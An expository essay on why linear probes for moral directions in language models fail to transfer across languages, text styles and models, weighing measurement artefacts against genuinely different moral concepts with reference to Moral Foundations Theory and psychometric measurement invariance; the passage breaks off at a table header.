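# When a moral direction in a language model fails to transfer: faulty measurement or different moral concepts

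## What it means for a moral direction to fail to transfer

A moral direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity that separates morally good text from morally bad text, or text about moral matters from neutral text. Researchers find one by training a small classifier on the numbers the model computes as it reads. They can then study how the model represents right and wrong without relying on its answers to moral questions.

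Researchers usually train the classifier in one setting, such as English sentences, and then test whether it transfers, meaning whether it also works on a language, type of text or persona (a character that the model speaks as) that was not in its training data. Sometimes transfer fails, and the classifier does little better than chance. The classifier may measure poorly outside the setting it was trained in, or the model may represent goodness differently in the new setting, in which case the failure is a finding about the model.

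### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. A researcher can average these lists across a text to get the text's activation at that layer. In a small model, the activation may have 2,048 numbers, so each text is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to tell two kinds of text apart. The standard probe is linear. It computes

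score = w·h − t

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and t is a single number, the threshold. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. A text with a score above zero counts as good, and a text with a score below zero counts as bad. Training adjusts w and t until the probe makes few mistakes on texts that people have already labelled.

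Geometrically, the direction w defines a line through the space, w·h gives a text's position along that line, and the threshold t marks the point where bad ends and good begins. Either the direction or the threshold can be wrong without the other being wrong, and much of what follows depends on distinguishing these two errors.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied this recipe to OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. Each training pair matched a sentence with moral content to a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The study trained a separate probe for each of six kinds of moral content at each of the model's 16 layers, using 32 pairs per probe, then divided w by its length to get a direction of length one. The probes classified unseen sentences almost perfectly, but with only 16 test sentences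 per category, even a perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 percent.

These directions separate moral from neutral text, so a sentence about a rescue and a sentence about a beating could both be classified as moral. Such a direction might therefore transfer perfectly to another language even if the model doesn't sort good from bad there as it does in English.

A successful probe shows that a distinction can be read from the activations, but it does not show whether the model uses that distinction when it writes. The distinction also need not be prominent. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group the moral sentences by their activations in a larger OLMo model, without labels, the groups barely matched the six categories. Agreement reached only 0.03 at the best layer, on a scale where chance gives about 0 and a perfect match gives 1.

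There are two ways to grade a probe. Accuracy is the share of texts that fall on the correct side of the threshold. Pair accuracy needs matched pairs, such as "She returned the wallet with the money" and "She returned the wallet without the money", and it is the share of pairs in which the good text scores above the bad one. (For a probe of moral against neutral text, read "moral" and "neutral".) The gap between the two scores in a pair is

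w·h(good) − w·h(bad)

and t has dropped out of it. Pair accuracy therefore tests the direction alone. The two grades can come far apart: on narrative text, Reblitz-Richardson's authority and loyalty probes were close to useless as classifiers, while their directions still ordered more than 95 percent of pairs correctly.

### Where the moral categories come from

The six categories in that experiment come from Moral Foundations Theory, as do the categories behind many other moral probes. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 to explain why moral judgements differ so much between cultures yet share recurring themes. They drew on evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology to name five "foundations" on which cultures build their moralities: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (often called sanctity). Some versions add liberty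 as a sixth.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) lists five criteria for a moral foundation. People invoke it when judging others' conduct, and they react to it with immediate feeling. It appears in most cultures, though not necessarily all. There is evidence that humans are innately prepared for it, and a sound evolutionary account of it already exists. Care and fairness are the "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are the "binding" foundations, which hold groups together.

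The theory is appealing because it groups odd-looking local rules under general categories. In 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Hardly anyone outside that community shares the rule, but it falls under purity, which is a concern available everywhere, according to the theory.

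Researchers still disagree about how many moral foundations there are. Atari and colleagues, who include founders of the theory, now split fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (everyone gets what they have earned). Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that five factors fit questionnaire answers from 11,496 people poorly, and settled on seven. Their model separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and purity from sanctity. Anyone who trains "a loyalty probe" assumes, perhaps without noticing, that loyalty is a single foundation. If the probe then performs poorly in a new language, one possible reason is that loyalty is more than one concept.

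The theory's questionnaire also has trouble transferring between populations. Atari and colleagues report that its short form failed tests of comparability across 27 countries, and that Iranians' raw scores can't be compared directly with Americans' because the two populations respond to the items differently. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has precise terms for such failures.

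### Measurement invariance

An instrument has measurement invariance if it relates to what it measures in the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against testing AI systems with human tests, gives the formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the hidden trait, g for the group and F for the distribution of answers. Among people with the same amount of the trait, the distribution of answers is the same in every group. For example, if a Dutch and a Korean respondent care equally about fairness, they are equally likely to give any particular answer.

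Survey researchers test for this with a factor model, in which one hidden trait lies behind the answers to several items. For each item,

x = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is how strongly the answer changes with the trait, and the intercept is the expected answer from someone at the trait's zero point. One fairness item in the questionnaire asks how relevant it is "whether or not some people were treated differently from others". If a translation made this sound harsher, so that everyone in one country answered half a point higher whatever they thought of fairness, the intercept would change. The loading would change if the translated phrase instead brought to mind good manners towards guests, because answers would then barely vary with concern for fairness.

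The tests come in three steps, each stricter than the one before. Configural invariance requires that the same items belong to the same traits in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one more unit of the trait has the same meaning in each group (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015, *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*). Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a common rule of thumb that a step fails if imposing it changes a standard index of the model's fit by more than 0.01.

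The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on which level of invariance holds. According to Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) in *Measurement Invariance*, researchers can compare how a trait relates to other things once configural and metric invariance hold. To compare averages, such as whether Poles care more about loyalty than Peruvians do, they also need scalar invariance. Few cross-national studies reach scalar invariance, and critics of the exact tests think them too strict. The revised moral foundations questionnaire does fairly well, reaching scalar invariance for every foundation except purity, according to *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, a set of university lecture notes.

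A failed step is harder to interpret than a passed one. According to *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* (2010), numerous theorists hold that loadings must be equal before anyone concludes that a trait has the same meaning across groups. Equal loadings are then necessary for claiming sameness, but unequal loadings do not prove that the meaning differs. The ambiguity is clearest at the configural step, where *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* says failure can mean either that the groups have different constructs or that the same construct shows up in different items.

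### From questionnaires to probes

Put an activation in place of the answers and the factor equation becomes

h = c + m × d + noise

Here m is +1 for a text that the model represents as good and −1 for one it represents as bad. The vector d is the shift that goodness produces in the activation, and it corresponds to the loadings. The vector c is the centre of the activations for texts in a given language, and it corresponds to the intercepts.

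The three levels of invariance correspond loosely to three questions about a new language or persona: whether any direction separates good text from bad (configural), whether it is the same direction as in English (metric), and whether the English threshold still works (scalar). A probe shows non-invariance when its direction or threshold behaves differently across languages or personas.

The correspondence is loose because a loading describes how the trait changes the answers, while a probe's weights describe how best to estimate the trait from the activations. If the noise in one coordinate correlates with the noise in another, the best probe tilts away from d to cancel some of that noise. The probe direction can therefore differ between two languages even when d is identical and only the noise differs. The closest thing to a loading is the difference between the average activations of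 the two kinds of text. Reblitz-Richardson computed both this difference and the probe direction and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Within a single model and language, the similarity was only 0.67 to 0.72.

There is also no accepted cut-off for calling two directions the same. Retraining on a random resample of the same 32 pairs gave directions with a cosine of roughly 0.8 to the original. A harder comparison used 30 English vignettes that other researchers had written and validated for the same foundations. In the larger OLMo model, the cosines between directions from the vignettes and directions from Reblitz-Richardson's own sentences ranged from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Two random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.01, so the agreement is probably real, but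 it is slight. Having only five vignettes per foundation can explain part of that. A cosine of 0.2 between an English and a Swahili direction is therefore little evidence about Swahili without a baseline from comparing English directions with each other.

The last mismatch is in the labels. Psychometricians infer a trait from the pattern of answers, without labels, while probe researchers start with labels that people have assigned. Those people and the model may disagree about which texts are good, and no level of measurement invariance covers that disagreement.

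### Languages A, B and C

A two-dimensional example can illustrate all of this. Suppose an English probe has w = (1, 0) and t = 0, so it scores a text by its first coordinate and ignores the second. Good English texts lie at (1, 0) and bad ones at (−1, 0), so they score 1 and −1, and the probe classifies them all correctly. A researcher then applies the probe, unchanged, to matched pairs in three invented languages.

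In language A the good texts lie at (4, 0) and the bad ones at (2, 0). All the scores are above zero, so the probe classifies every text as good and is right about half of them. But each good text scores higher than its partner, 4 to 2, so pair accuracy is 100 percent. The direction d is still (1, 0), and only the centre c has moved, from (0, 0) to (3, 0). Setting t to 3 makes the probe classify every text correctly. If the texts are translations of the English ones, a likely explanation is an offset unrelated to morality, since good and bad deeds have moved by the same amount. If speakers of A wrote the texts, a stricter local standard could also explain the shift, where a deed that scores 2 would count as good in English but not in A.

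In language B, the good texts lie at (0, 1) and the bad ones at (0, −1), with random noise in the first coordinate. The English probe's scores depend only on that noise, so its accuracy and pair accuracy are both near 50 percent. A new probe trained on language B has w = (0, 1) and separates the texts perfectly.

In language C, texts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), on the same axis as in English, but in half of the pairs the text that speakers of C call good is at (−1, 0) and the bad one is at (1, 0). Accuracy and pair accuracy are both 50 percent. Retraining on this axis does not help, because half of the texts at each point are labeled "good", so no threshold or sign can beat chance. If every pair were reversed, pair accuracy would be 0 and flipping the sign would fix it. The Brahmin mourning rule shows how such a language could arise. Raters who hold the rule would mark down a sentence in which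 a son visits the barber a week after his father's funeral, while a model trained mostly on Western text might place the same sentence among the innocent ones.

| Language | Good texts | Bad texts | Accuracy | Pair accuracy | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 100% | not needed |
| A | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 100% | 100% with t = 3 |
| B | (noise, 1) | (noise, −1) | about 50% | about 50% | 100% with w = (0, 1) |
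| C | half at (1, 0), half at (−1, 0) | half at (1, 0), half at (−1, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% on the English axis |

In a real model, language C is harder to recognise. A probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can fit almost any labels on 64 training sentences, even random ones, so a retrained probe's success counts only on sentences outside its training set. A real model also has thousands of coordinates besides the English moral axis. If some of these encode how speakers of C judge such cases, a retrained probe may use them, and C will look just like B.

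### The dilemma

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these languages, because it is about 50 percent whether the threshold has shifted (A), the direction has changed (B), or the model and the raters disagree about cases (C). Pair accuracy distinguishes A from the other two. Retraining and testing on fresh text can separate B from C, at least in the simple version, but B remains ambiguous after all these measurements.

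A result like the one in language B cannot show whether the concept has changed or only its encoding, because two different models could produce it. The first model has one notion of goodness and stores it in different coordinates for different languages. In the second, the coordinate that matches the labels in language B holds something else, such as conformity with what village elders expect. It matches because the good deeds in the test pairs happen to be deeds that elders approve of. If the texts lie at the same points in both models, the English probe fails on both and the retrained probe succeeds on both, with identical scores.

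A failed transfer has two main interpretations. The defect reading is that the probe, its data or its threshold is faulty, and the difference reading is that the model represents different moral concepts. The failure alone may support neither reading.

It is easy to pass over the ambiguity in practice. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which deals with safe and unsafe prompts and not with morality, trains a probe on English and applies it unchanged to other languages. The probe has the form

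p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ turns the score into a probability and b is simply −t. The paper takes reduced confidence as a sign that the model keeps separate representations for separate languages. That is how B would look. But p also changes when the centre of a language moves, as in A, and when the model and the labels disagree, as in C. The paper does centre its activations before probing, and whether that helps depends on which average one subtracts: each language's own average would cancel a shift like A's (given equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts), and the English average would not.

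Probes can also fail to transfer between models. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which ethical frameworks a model was reasoning with, then swapped them between a Llama and a Qwen model. The swapped probes did between 32.5 and 47.6 percent worse than probes trained on the target model itself, and no better than a fixed guess based on that model's overall mix of frameworks. The paper concludes that model-specific components dominate and does not claim a universal representation. This seems right about encoding, but it is weak evidence about concepts. Separately trained models need not arrange their coordinates alike, so we should expect a result like B between them even if they shared every moral concept. Two languages inside one model pass through the same weights and could share a direction, so a B there is more surprising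 and is stronger evidence for the difference reading, though the model may merely have learned two encodings.

Survey researchers face the same problem with people. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* (2022) addresses one case, in which a group that reports lower satisfaction may be less satisfied or may answer the items differently. When measurement invariance fails, Meitinger and colleagues first ask whether the test was too strict. They then distinguish construct bias, where the thing measured differs between cultures, from item bias, such as a poor translation, and method bias, such as a different way of collecting the data. For a probe, the counterparts would be a model with a different concept of goodness, a mistranslated sentence, and a set of texts that differ from the training set in length or style. Survey researchers can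 also interview respondents about what they took a question to mean. Researchers can ask a language model the same thing, but its reply is more text from the same system and may not describe the activations.

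## The case that the probe is at fault

Probes fail to transfer even where no cultural difference is possible. A probe trained on English sentences about undisputed facts can fail on another set of such sentences in the same model. If these failures are common, we can explain a moral probe's failure on Swahili text without assuming that the model has a second concept of goodness.

### Failures within English

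Medical facts make a useful control because whether a drug treats a disease does not depend on the culture of the person asking. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes in four open models to tell right from wrong answers to exam questions. They paired each of 500 questions with a right and a wrong answer, then had a language model rewrite both versions in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained the main probes only on the textbook versions.

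The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Like pair accuracy, AUROC needs no threshold, but it compares each text with every text of the other kind, not only with its partner. A change of style lowered AUROC by 0.095 on average, and a change of medical specialty lowered it by about 0.03. Moving to other English exam collections lowered it by 0.12 for one and 0.21 for another. The collection with the larger loss comes from Indian entrance exams, so local conventions may play some part, but Mishra and colleagues found that question format did not explain the loss. They suggest that the probe's signal partly reflects the structure of a dataset, not medical knowledge alone. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, moving the threshold would not repair any of these losses.

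A probe can even rank some kinds of statements backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements. From layer 4 on, they were nearly perfect on plain statements, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

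*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points to a likely cause of such reversals. For each probe, it trains a second classifier on short sequences of words, without the model's activations, and tests it on the same new dataset. One published probe, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, scored 7 percent on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and the wording-only classifier scored 0. Statements with a big number first tend to be true in the first dataset and false in the second, so any classifier that relies on the position of the numbers will get the second dataset backwards. If the two datasets had been in English and Chinese, a score of 7 percent might have looked like evidence that the languages have opposite concepts of truth.

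This problem may be less severe in larger models. The same probe scored 55 percent in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is near chance but no longer reversed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction become more consistent in more capable models. Much of the evidence on moral probes comes from models with a few billion parameters, where we should expect more failures of this kind.

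A probe trained on narrow data can also miss a direction that works in every setting. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind, but one trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on ordinary true and false statements. Training on all the kinds together produced directions that did well on each. By analogy, a moral probe trained on English might fail on Swahili even if some direction works in both languages.

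However, a single direction can work in both languages even if they encode goodness differently. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, good and bad texts differ along the first coordinate in English and along the second in language B. A probe with w = (1, 1) would classify both correctly, provided the noise in B's first coordinate is small. So if a jointly trained probe succeeds, the original failure to transfer is weaker evidence that the concepts differ, but the success doesn't show that they are the same.

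### When only the threshold moves

The main evidence on moral probes comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who trained six foundation probes to separate moral from neutral text on plain English statements. Reblitz-Richardson then tested them on 300 short narrative dilemmas, 20 for every pair of foundations, each with a matched neutral sentence. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated both the statements and the dilemmas from handwritten examples, so the test changed the type of text but not its language or source.

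The study graded the classifiers with Youden's J:

J = (share of moral texts classified as moral) − (share of neutral texts classified as moral)

A perfect classifier has J = 1, and one that does no better than chance has J = 0. With equal numbers of moral and neutral texts, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so a J of 0.2 means 60 percent accuracy. The authority and loyalty probes fell below 0.2 on the dilemmas, while the care and fairness probes transferred well. Transfer was lower in the larger OLMo model, at 54.0 percent with 7 billion parameters compared with 61.3 percent in the smaller one.

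Pair accuracy, by contrast, stayed above 95 percent for all six foundations. Directions computed as a difference of averages did almost as well, and their lowest accuracy was about 91 percent, for authority. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the direction had stayed the same and only the threshold had moved.

The dilemmas produce smaller activations than the plain statements, which suggests how this can happen. Suppose moral statements have w·h = 4, neutral ones have w·h = 1, and the threshold is 2. If a change of style shrinks every activation to 40 percent of its size, the values become 1.6 and 0.4. Both are below the threshold, so the probe classifies everything as neutral, even though moral statements still score higher than neutral ones.

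The pattern of failures also looks cultural, even though both sets of texts were in English. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) reports that researchers believe care and fairness are the most universal foundations, while authority norms vary most between countries. If the dilemmas had been in Polish, a researcher could easily have attributed the result to Poles and Americans agreeing about care and disagreeing about authority.

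High pair accuracy shows that the direction orders texts correctly within pairs, but it does not guarantee that any single threshold would separate moral texts from neutral ones. For example, the moral and neutral texts in three pairs might score 5 and 4, 1 and 0, and −3 and −4. Pair accuracy is then 100 percent, but no threshold classifies more than four of the six texts correctly, because scores differ more between topics than between moral and neutral texts on the same topic. Reblitz-Richardson gives only an upper bound on J for authority and loyalty, so this could explain some of the loss. It would still be a fault of measurement, but recalibration wouldn't fix it.

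*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tested the remedy on a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, keeping the direction fixed and choosing a new threshold for each dataset. Performance rose by between 2.7 and 23.7 percent, and ended on average only 2.6 percent below that of directions derived from the target dataset. Most of the apparent failure to transfer in that study therefore came from a misplaced threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for harmful prompts, also advises recalibrating the threshold on every new dataset.

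### A baseline from the same language

Researchers often compare languages by the cosine between their moral directions. But an English direction and a Swahili direction come from different datasets as well as different languages, so a low cosine is weak evidence that the languages encode different moral concepts unless there is a baseline from two English datasets of the same size.

For the moral foundations, the baseline is the range of cosines, 0.07 to 0.21, that Reblitz-Richardson found in English between the study's own sentences and the validated vignettes. An English–Swahili cosine of 0.15, from datasets this small, would fall within that range.

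Having only five vignettes per foundation lowers these cosines because each estimated direction is the true direction plus sampling error. If two independent estimates of the same true direction have cosines r₁ and r₂ with it, their expected cosine with each other is about r₁ × r₂, which is below 1 even though only the samples differ.

Resampling gives an idea of r. If retraining on a random resample gives a cosine of b with the original direction, then approximately

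r = √(2 − 1/b²)

With b = 0.8, a typical value in this study, r is 0.66. The vignette sample is about a sixth as large (five rather than 32), which raises the sampling variance and lowers r to about 0.33. The expected cosine is therefore 0.66 × 0.33, or about 0.22. Small samples alone could explain nearly all of the disagreement between the two English datasets.

The estimate is rough because b ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 in the larger model, which supplied the cross-dataset figures, and this gives an expected cosine anywhere from 0.03 to 0.35. The calculation also assumes that vignettes vary as much as the study's own pairs, and it takes b from trained probes, although the cross-dataset figures used differences of averages. Still, the observed cosines fall within that range, so they don't show that English contains several versions of each foundation. For the same reason, a similar cosine between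 two languages would not show that the languages differ. A study with thousands of sentences per language has a higher baseline and would need to measure it.

Cosines also depend on the choice of neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.013 between six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, when each was measured against individually matched neutral sentences. The average was 0.53 for six concepts measured against one shared pool of neutral sentences. A choice like this could make two languages look similar or different.

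It is also unclear how much a low cosine matters. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared truth probes from different question-answering tasks in English. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and transfer succeeded only between probes whose directions were aligned. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that the angle between two models' directions was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. Both results are geometrically possible. If good texts lie at (1, 1) and bad ones at (−1, −1), probes with w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) are perpendicular, and both classify every text correctly. When texts differ along many coordinates, directions can diverge without reducing transfer, so it is safer to measure transfer directly.

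### Sixteen languages and their share of the data

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of value directions across languages. It covers seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. It includes 16 languages, ranging from English to Chichewa, and three model families with very different mixtures of training data.

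For each concept and language, the study used the average difference in activation between the positive and negative texts of its training pairs as the direction. It then measured pair accuracy on new pairs, so a misplaced threshold can't explain any of its results. Directions existed nearly everywhere. Accuracy was at least 65 percent in every language known to be in a model's training data, and above 81 percent in 10 of 12 languages for the largest BLOOMZ model.

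How similar the directions were depended on the training data. English makes up 89.7 percent of LLaMA2's data, and there the English directions stood apart while the other languages' directions resembled one another. In BLOOMZ, where English has 30 percent, English was among the languages with similar directions. The odd ones out were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, which have the smallest shares, from about half a percent down to 0.00007 percent. (Spanish was also inconsistent with other languages in BLOOMZ, which the study leaves unexplained.)

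This is hard to explain by a simple cultural difference, because English went from outlier to typical when the model changed, even though the English texts and the culture of English speakers stayed the same.

Transfer followed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues counted transfer as successful if a direction from one language did at least as well in a second language as that language's own direction. In LLaMA2 and Qwen, transfer ran mostly from languages with a lot of training data to languages with little. BLOOMZ was trained on more balanced data, and its directions transferred both ways, except for the languages with the least data. These results are easy to explain if the probe is at fault. A model that has read little Finnish would produce noisy activations for Finnish text, so a direction estimated from them would be worse than one borrowed from English.

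The study also added directions to a model's activations as it wrote, to change its behavior. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 normally followed 6 percent of harmful instructions in languages other than English. Adding each language's own harmfulness direction raised this to 97 percent, and adding the English direction raised it to 94 percent. The English direction worked almost as well even though, averaged over the seven concepts, this model's English directions pointed differently from those of the other languages.

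This study has two weaknesses as evidence for the defect reading. First, a small share of training data is a fact about the model, not a fault in the probe. It supports the defect reading only in the broad sense that the model represents goodness poorly, rather than having a different concept of it. Second, the design favours the English direction, because every text and its label came from an English original. If Swahili speakers counted different things as fair, these texts would not show it. Xu and colleagues leave cultural differences to future research, and note that errors in transfer may come from differences in values.

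Later work confirms the link with training data, but the amount of data may not fully explain differences in consistency. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) measured how consistently models answer in eight languages. Consistency fell as languages with less data were added to the comparison, and rose when the order was reversed. The paper describes this as an association rather than a cause, because data share is correlated with script, language family, region and translation quality. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) also found that consistency varied with the resources available for a language, but it was lower in culturally sensitive subjects than in science and mathematics. A language's overall share of the data cannot explain that difference on its own. Perhaps text about local customs is especially scarce,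 or perhaps the models represent those subjects differently in different languages. Both papers score answers rather than activations, so they provide only indirect evidence about moral directions.

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a closer successor, tests 12 values from a Chinese value system, including harmony, patriotism and dedication, using dilemmas that draw on reports in *People's Daily*. Directions derived from Chinese text shifted models towards the same values in all five other languages tested, even though these values would be good candidates for directions that work in only one language. Without any intervention, the models' answers varied with language, so a direction can transfer between languages even when a model's judgements differ between them. The texts in the other languages were again translations, this time from Chinese, so this study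 too could not detect a meaning of patriotism, for example, that is specific to one of those languages.

### How much translation could explain

Nearly all of these comparisons rely on translated text, and a bad translation can ruin a probe test without any fault in the model. If it erases the moral difference between the two texts of a pair, the direction can do no better than guess on that pair. For a direction that is otherwise right 95 percent of the time, pair accuracy becomes

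0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q

where q is the share of pairs that lose their moral difference. To bring pair accuracy down to 65 percent, q would have to be two thirds.

Modern translation into a major language is much better than that. Skórski had Claude Sonnet translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish and kept the moral-foundation labels that human annotators had given the originals. The translations had an average cosine of 0.89 with their originals on a multilingual measure of sentence similarity. Classifiers using the Polish texts did almost as well as those using the English ones, with a median AUROC gap of 0.018. A language model that checked samples of the translations found errors such as reversed meanings or untranslated passages in only 1.5 percent of them, but that model was also Claude Sonnet.

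The study compares how well classifiers do in each language. The results are good evidence that moral content survives translation into Polish, but the comparison doesn't test transfer, and an English probe might still fail on the Polish text. Some translations were also coarser than the originals (one turned a neutral phrase for sex into a vulgar one), and such changes in style can shift a probe's threshold.

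The AUROC gap was largest for authority. A small loss in translation, or in the sentence encoder's handling of Polish, is a simpler explanation than Skórski's, which is that Polish discourse expresses authority differently. The data can't support Skórski's explanation because the texts are translations of English posts, and the labels come from annotators who read the English versions.

Polish is also easier to machine-translate than Chichewa, and Xu and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate for all 15 of their non-English languages. Translation error may well add to the failures in the languages with the least data, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern, because English stood apart from the other languages in LLaMA2 but not in BLOOMZ, which processed the same translations. Xu and colleagues make a weaker argument, that translated text tends to resemble its source, so translation should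 have pulled the other languages towards English. But English was the only untranslated language, and traces of machine translation could have made the other 15 resemble one another.

### Who has to prove what

Measurement artefacts are common, but that does not show that every failure to transfer is an artefact. Faulty measurement and different moral concepts can also occur together, since a language with little training data may belong to a community whose morality differs from that of most English text.

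Even within English, some failures reflect the model rather than the probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred better between ordinary truth and sycophantic lies in base models than in the chat models trained from them. Chat training had pushed the two directions apart, so the failure in the chat model partly reflected a real change in the model. The within-English results also cover only truth, answerability, harmful prompts and the line between moral and neutral text. None concerns a direction that separates good from bad, so applying them to goodness is an argument by analogy.

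Defenders of the defect reading can reply that the burden of proof has moved to those who infer different concepts, because a failure is weaker evidence of different concepts the more often probes fail when the concepts are the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe fails 90 percent of the time when two languages have different moral concepts and 60 percent of the time when they have the same one. A failure then multiplies the odds of different concepts by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a 20 percent credence in different concepts to 27 percent. If probes failed in only 5 percent of same-concept cases, a failure would raise that credence from 20 to 82 percent.

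Showing that a model has different moral concepts in different languages therefore requires evidence that measurement artefacts would not also produce. Such evidence might be a match between a model's judgements in a language and the values of the people who speak it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looked for this match in six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian. The model's moral judgements changed with the language, but its language-specific associations with moral values matched those of the corresponding communities only sparsely and inconsistently. This counts against the idea that a model adopts local morality when it changes language, though its concepts could still differ between languages without matching those of any human community. Stronger evidence of different concepts would have to come from activations, as in the English–Chinese probe study discussed in the next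 section, and from controls that separate the possible causes.

The reply seems right about what a failed transfer alone can establish. But it doesn't show that the concepts are the same, because that is also a claim about the model. A miscalibrated threshold explains why a probe misclassified Swahili sentences, but not what the model represents when it processes them.

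## The case that the model holds different moral concepts

Language models learn by predicting text, and much of that text praises or condemns what people do. Writers who accept the Brahmin mourning rule condemn a son who visits the barber a week after his father's funeral, while most English writers would see nothing wrong with it. To predict both groups well, a model has to represent the visit as bad in one setting and harmless in the other. A probe that scored the visit as harmless everywhere would then misreport what the model represents. If this account is right, a moral direction can fail to transfer between communities with different norms even when the measurement is sound, and perfect transfer would mean the probe was faulty.

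Cultures may also differ in how they understand a moral concept, not only in individual rules. Xu and colleagues set cultural variation aside in their 16-language study, but they acknowledge that some cultures understand duty mainly as individual responsibility and others mainly as social obligation. A model that learned both would have two notions of duty that share some cases but not all.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, argue that the value of consistency across languages depends on the subject. A model should give the same answer in every language when people can check that answer externally, as with medical facts. But consistency on social and cultural norms may be a distortion, since it could mean that one community's norms have displaced everyone else's.

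This argument changes how likely it is, before anyone runs a probe, that the model holds different moral concepts. Someone persuaded by Vicario and colleagues might start at 50 percent. With the invented figures from the previous section, a failed transfer would then raise that to 60 percent. The failed transfer is still weak evidence, and most of the final credence comes from the starting one.

Training can also make a model's moral scores consistent across languages. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) examined a version of an older model, XLM-R, whose training had pushed each sentence and its translation towards the same representation. Its moral scores agreed more closely between languages than any model in the study agreed with human raters. They think this agreement is probably an artificial similarity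 to English that erased cultural differences.

### English and Chinese in Llama 3.1

The most direct evidence that the model holds different moral concepts comes from *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which compared English and Chinese inside Llama 3.1. Hu and colleagues started from a separate dictionary of moral words for each language, whereas Xu and colleagues had translated English texts. The compilers of the Chinese dictionary designed it to capture concepts such as filial piety, so this study had a chance of finding differences that translated texts would miss.

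Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned the dictionary words into pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair start with the same neutral context and have similar length and grammar, but one continues in a virtuous way and the other in a vicious way. In a pair set at an animal shelter, the speaker volunteers out of compassion in one sentence and ignores the animals out of apathy in the other.

The study split each of the five foundations into virtue and vice, which gives ten categories. For every category in each language, Hu and colleagues trained a probe to separate its texts from a sample of the other nine categories. They then applied each probe to the other language and calculated

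δ = (accuracy of the English probe on Chinese) − (accuracy of the Chinese probe on English)

A δ near zero means that the probes transfer equally well, or equally badly, in both directions. A negative δ means that the Chinese probe does better on English than the English probe does on Chinese. Hu and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that one language's concept includes the other's, and they take the broader concept to be that of the language whose probe transfers better.

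Suppose that English care texts cover only compassion, while Chinese care texts are split equally between compassion and formal duties of benevolence. The Chinese probe would identify every English care text, but the English probe would identify only half of the Chinese ones. If both probes correctly reject all other texts, then on balanced tests the Chinese probe is 100 percent accurate and the English probe is 75 percent accurate. δ is then 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which is close to what the study found for care.

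| Category | δ | Broader concept, according to Hu and colleagues | Their explanation |
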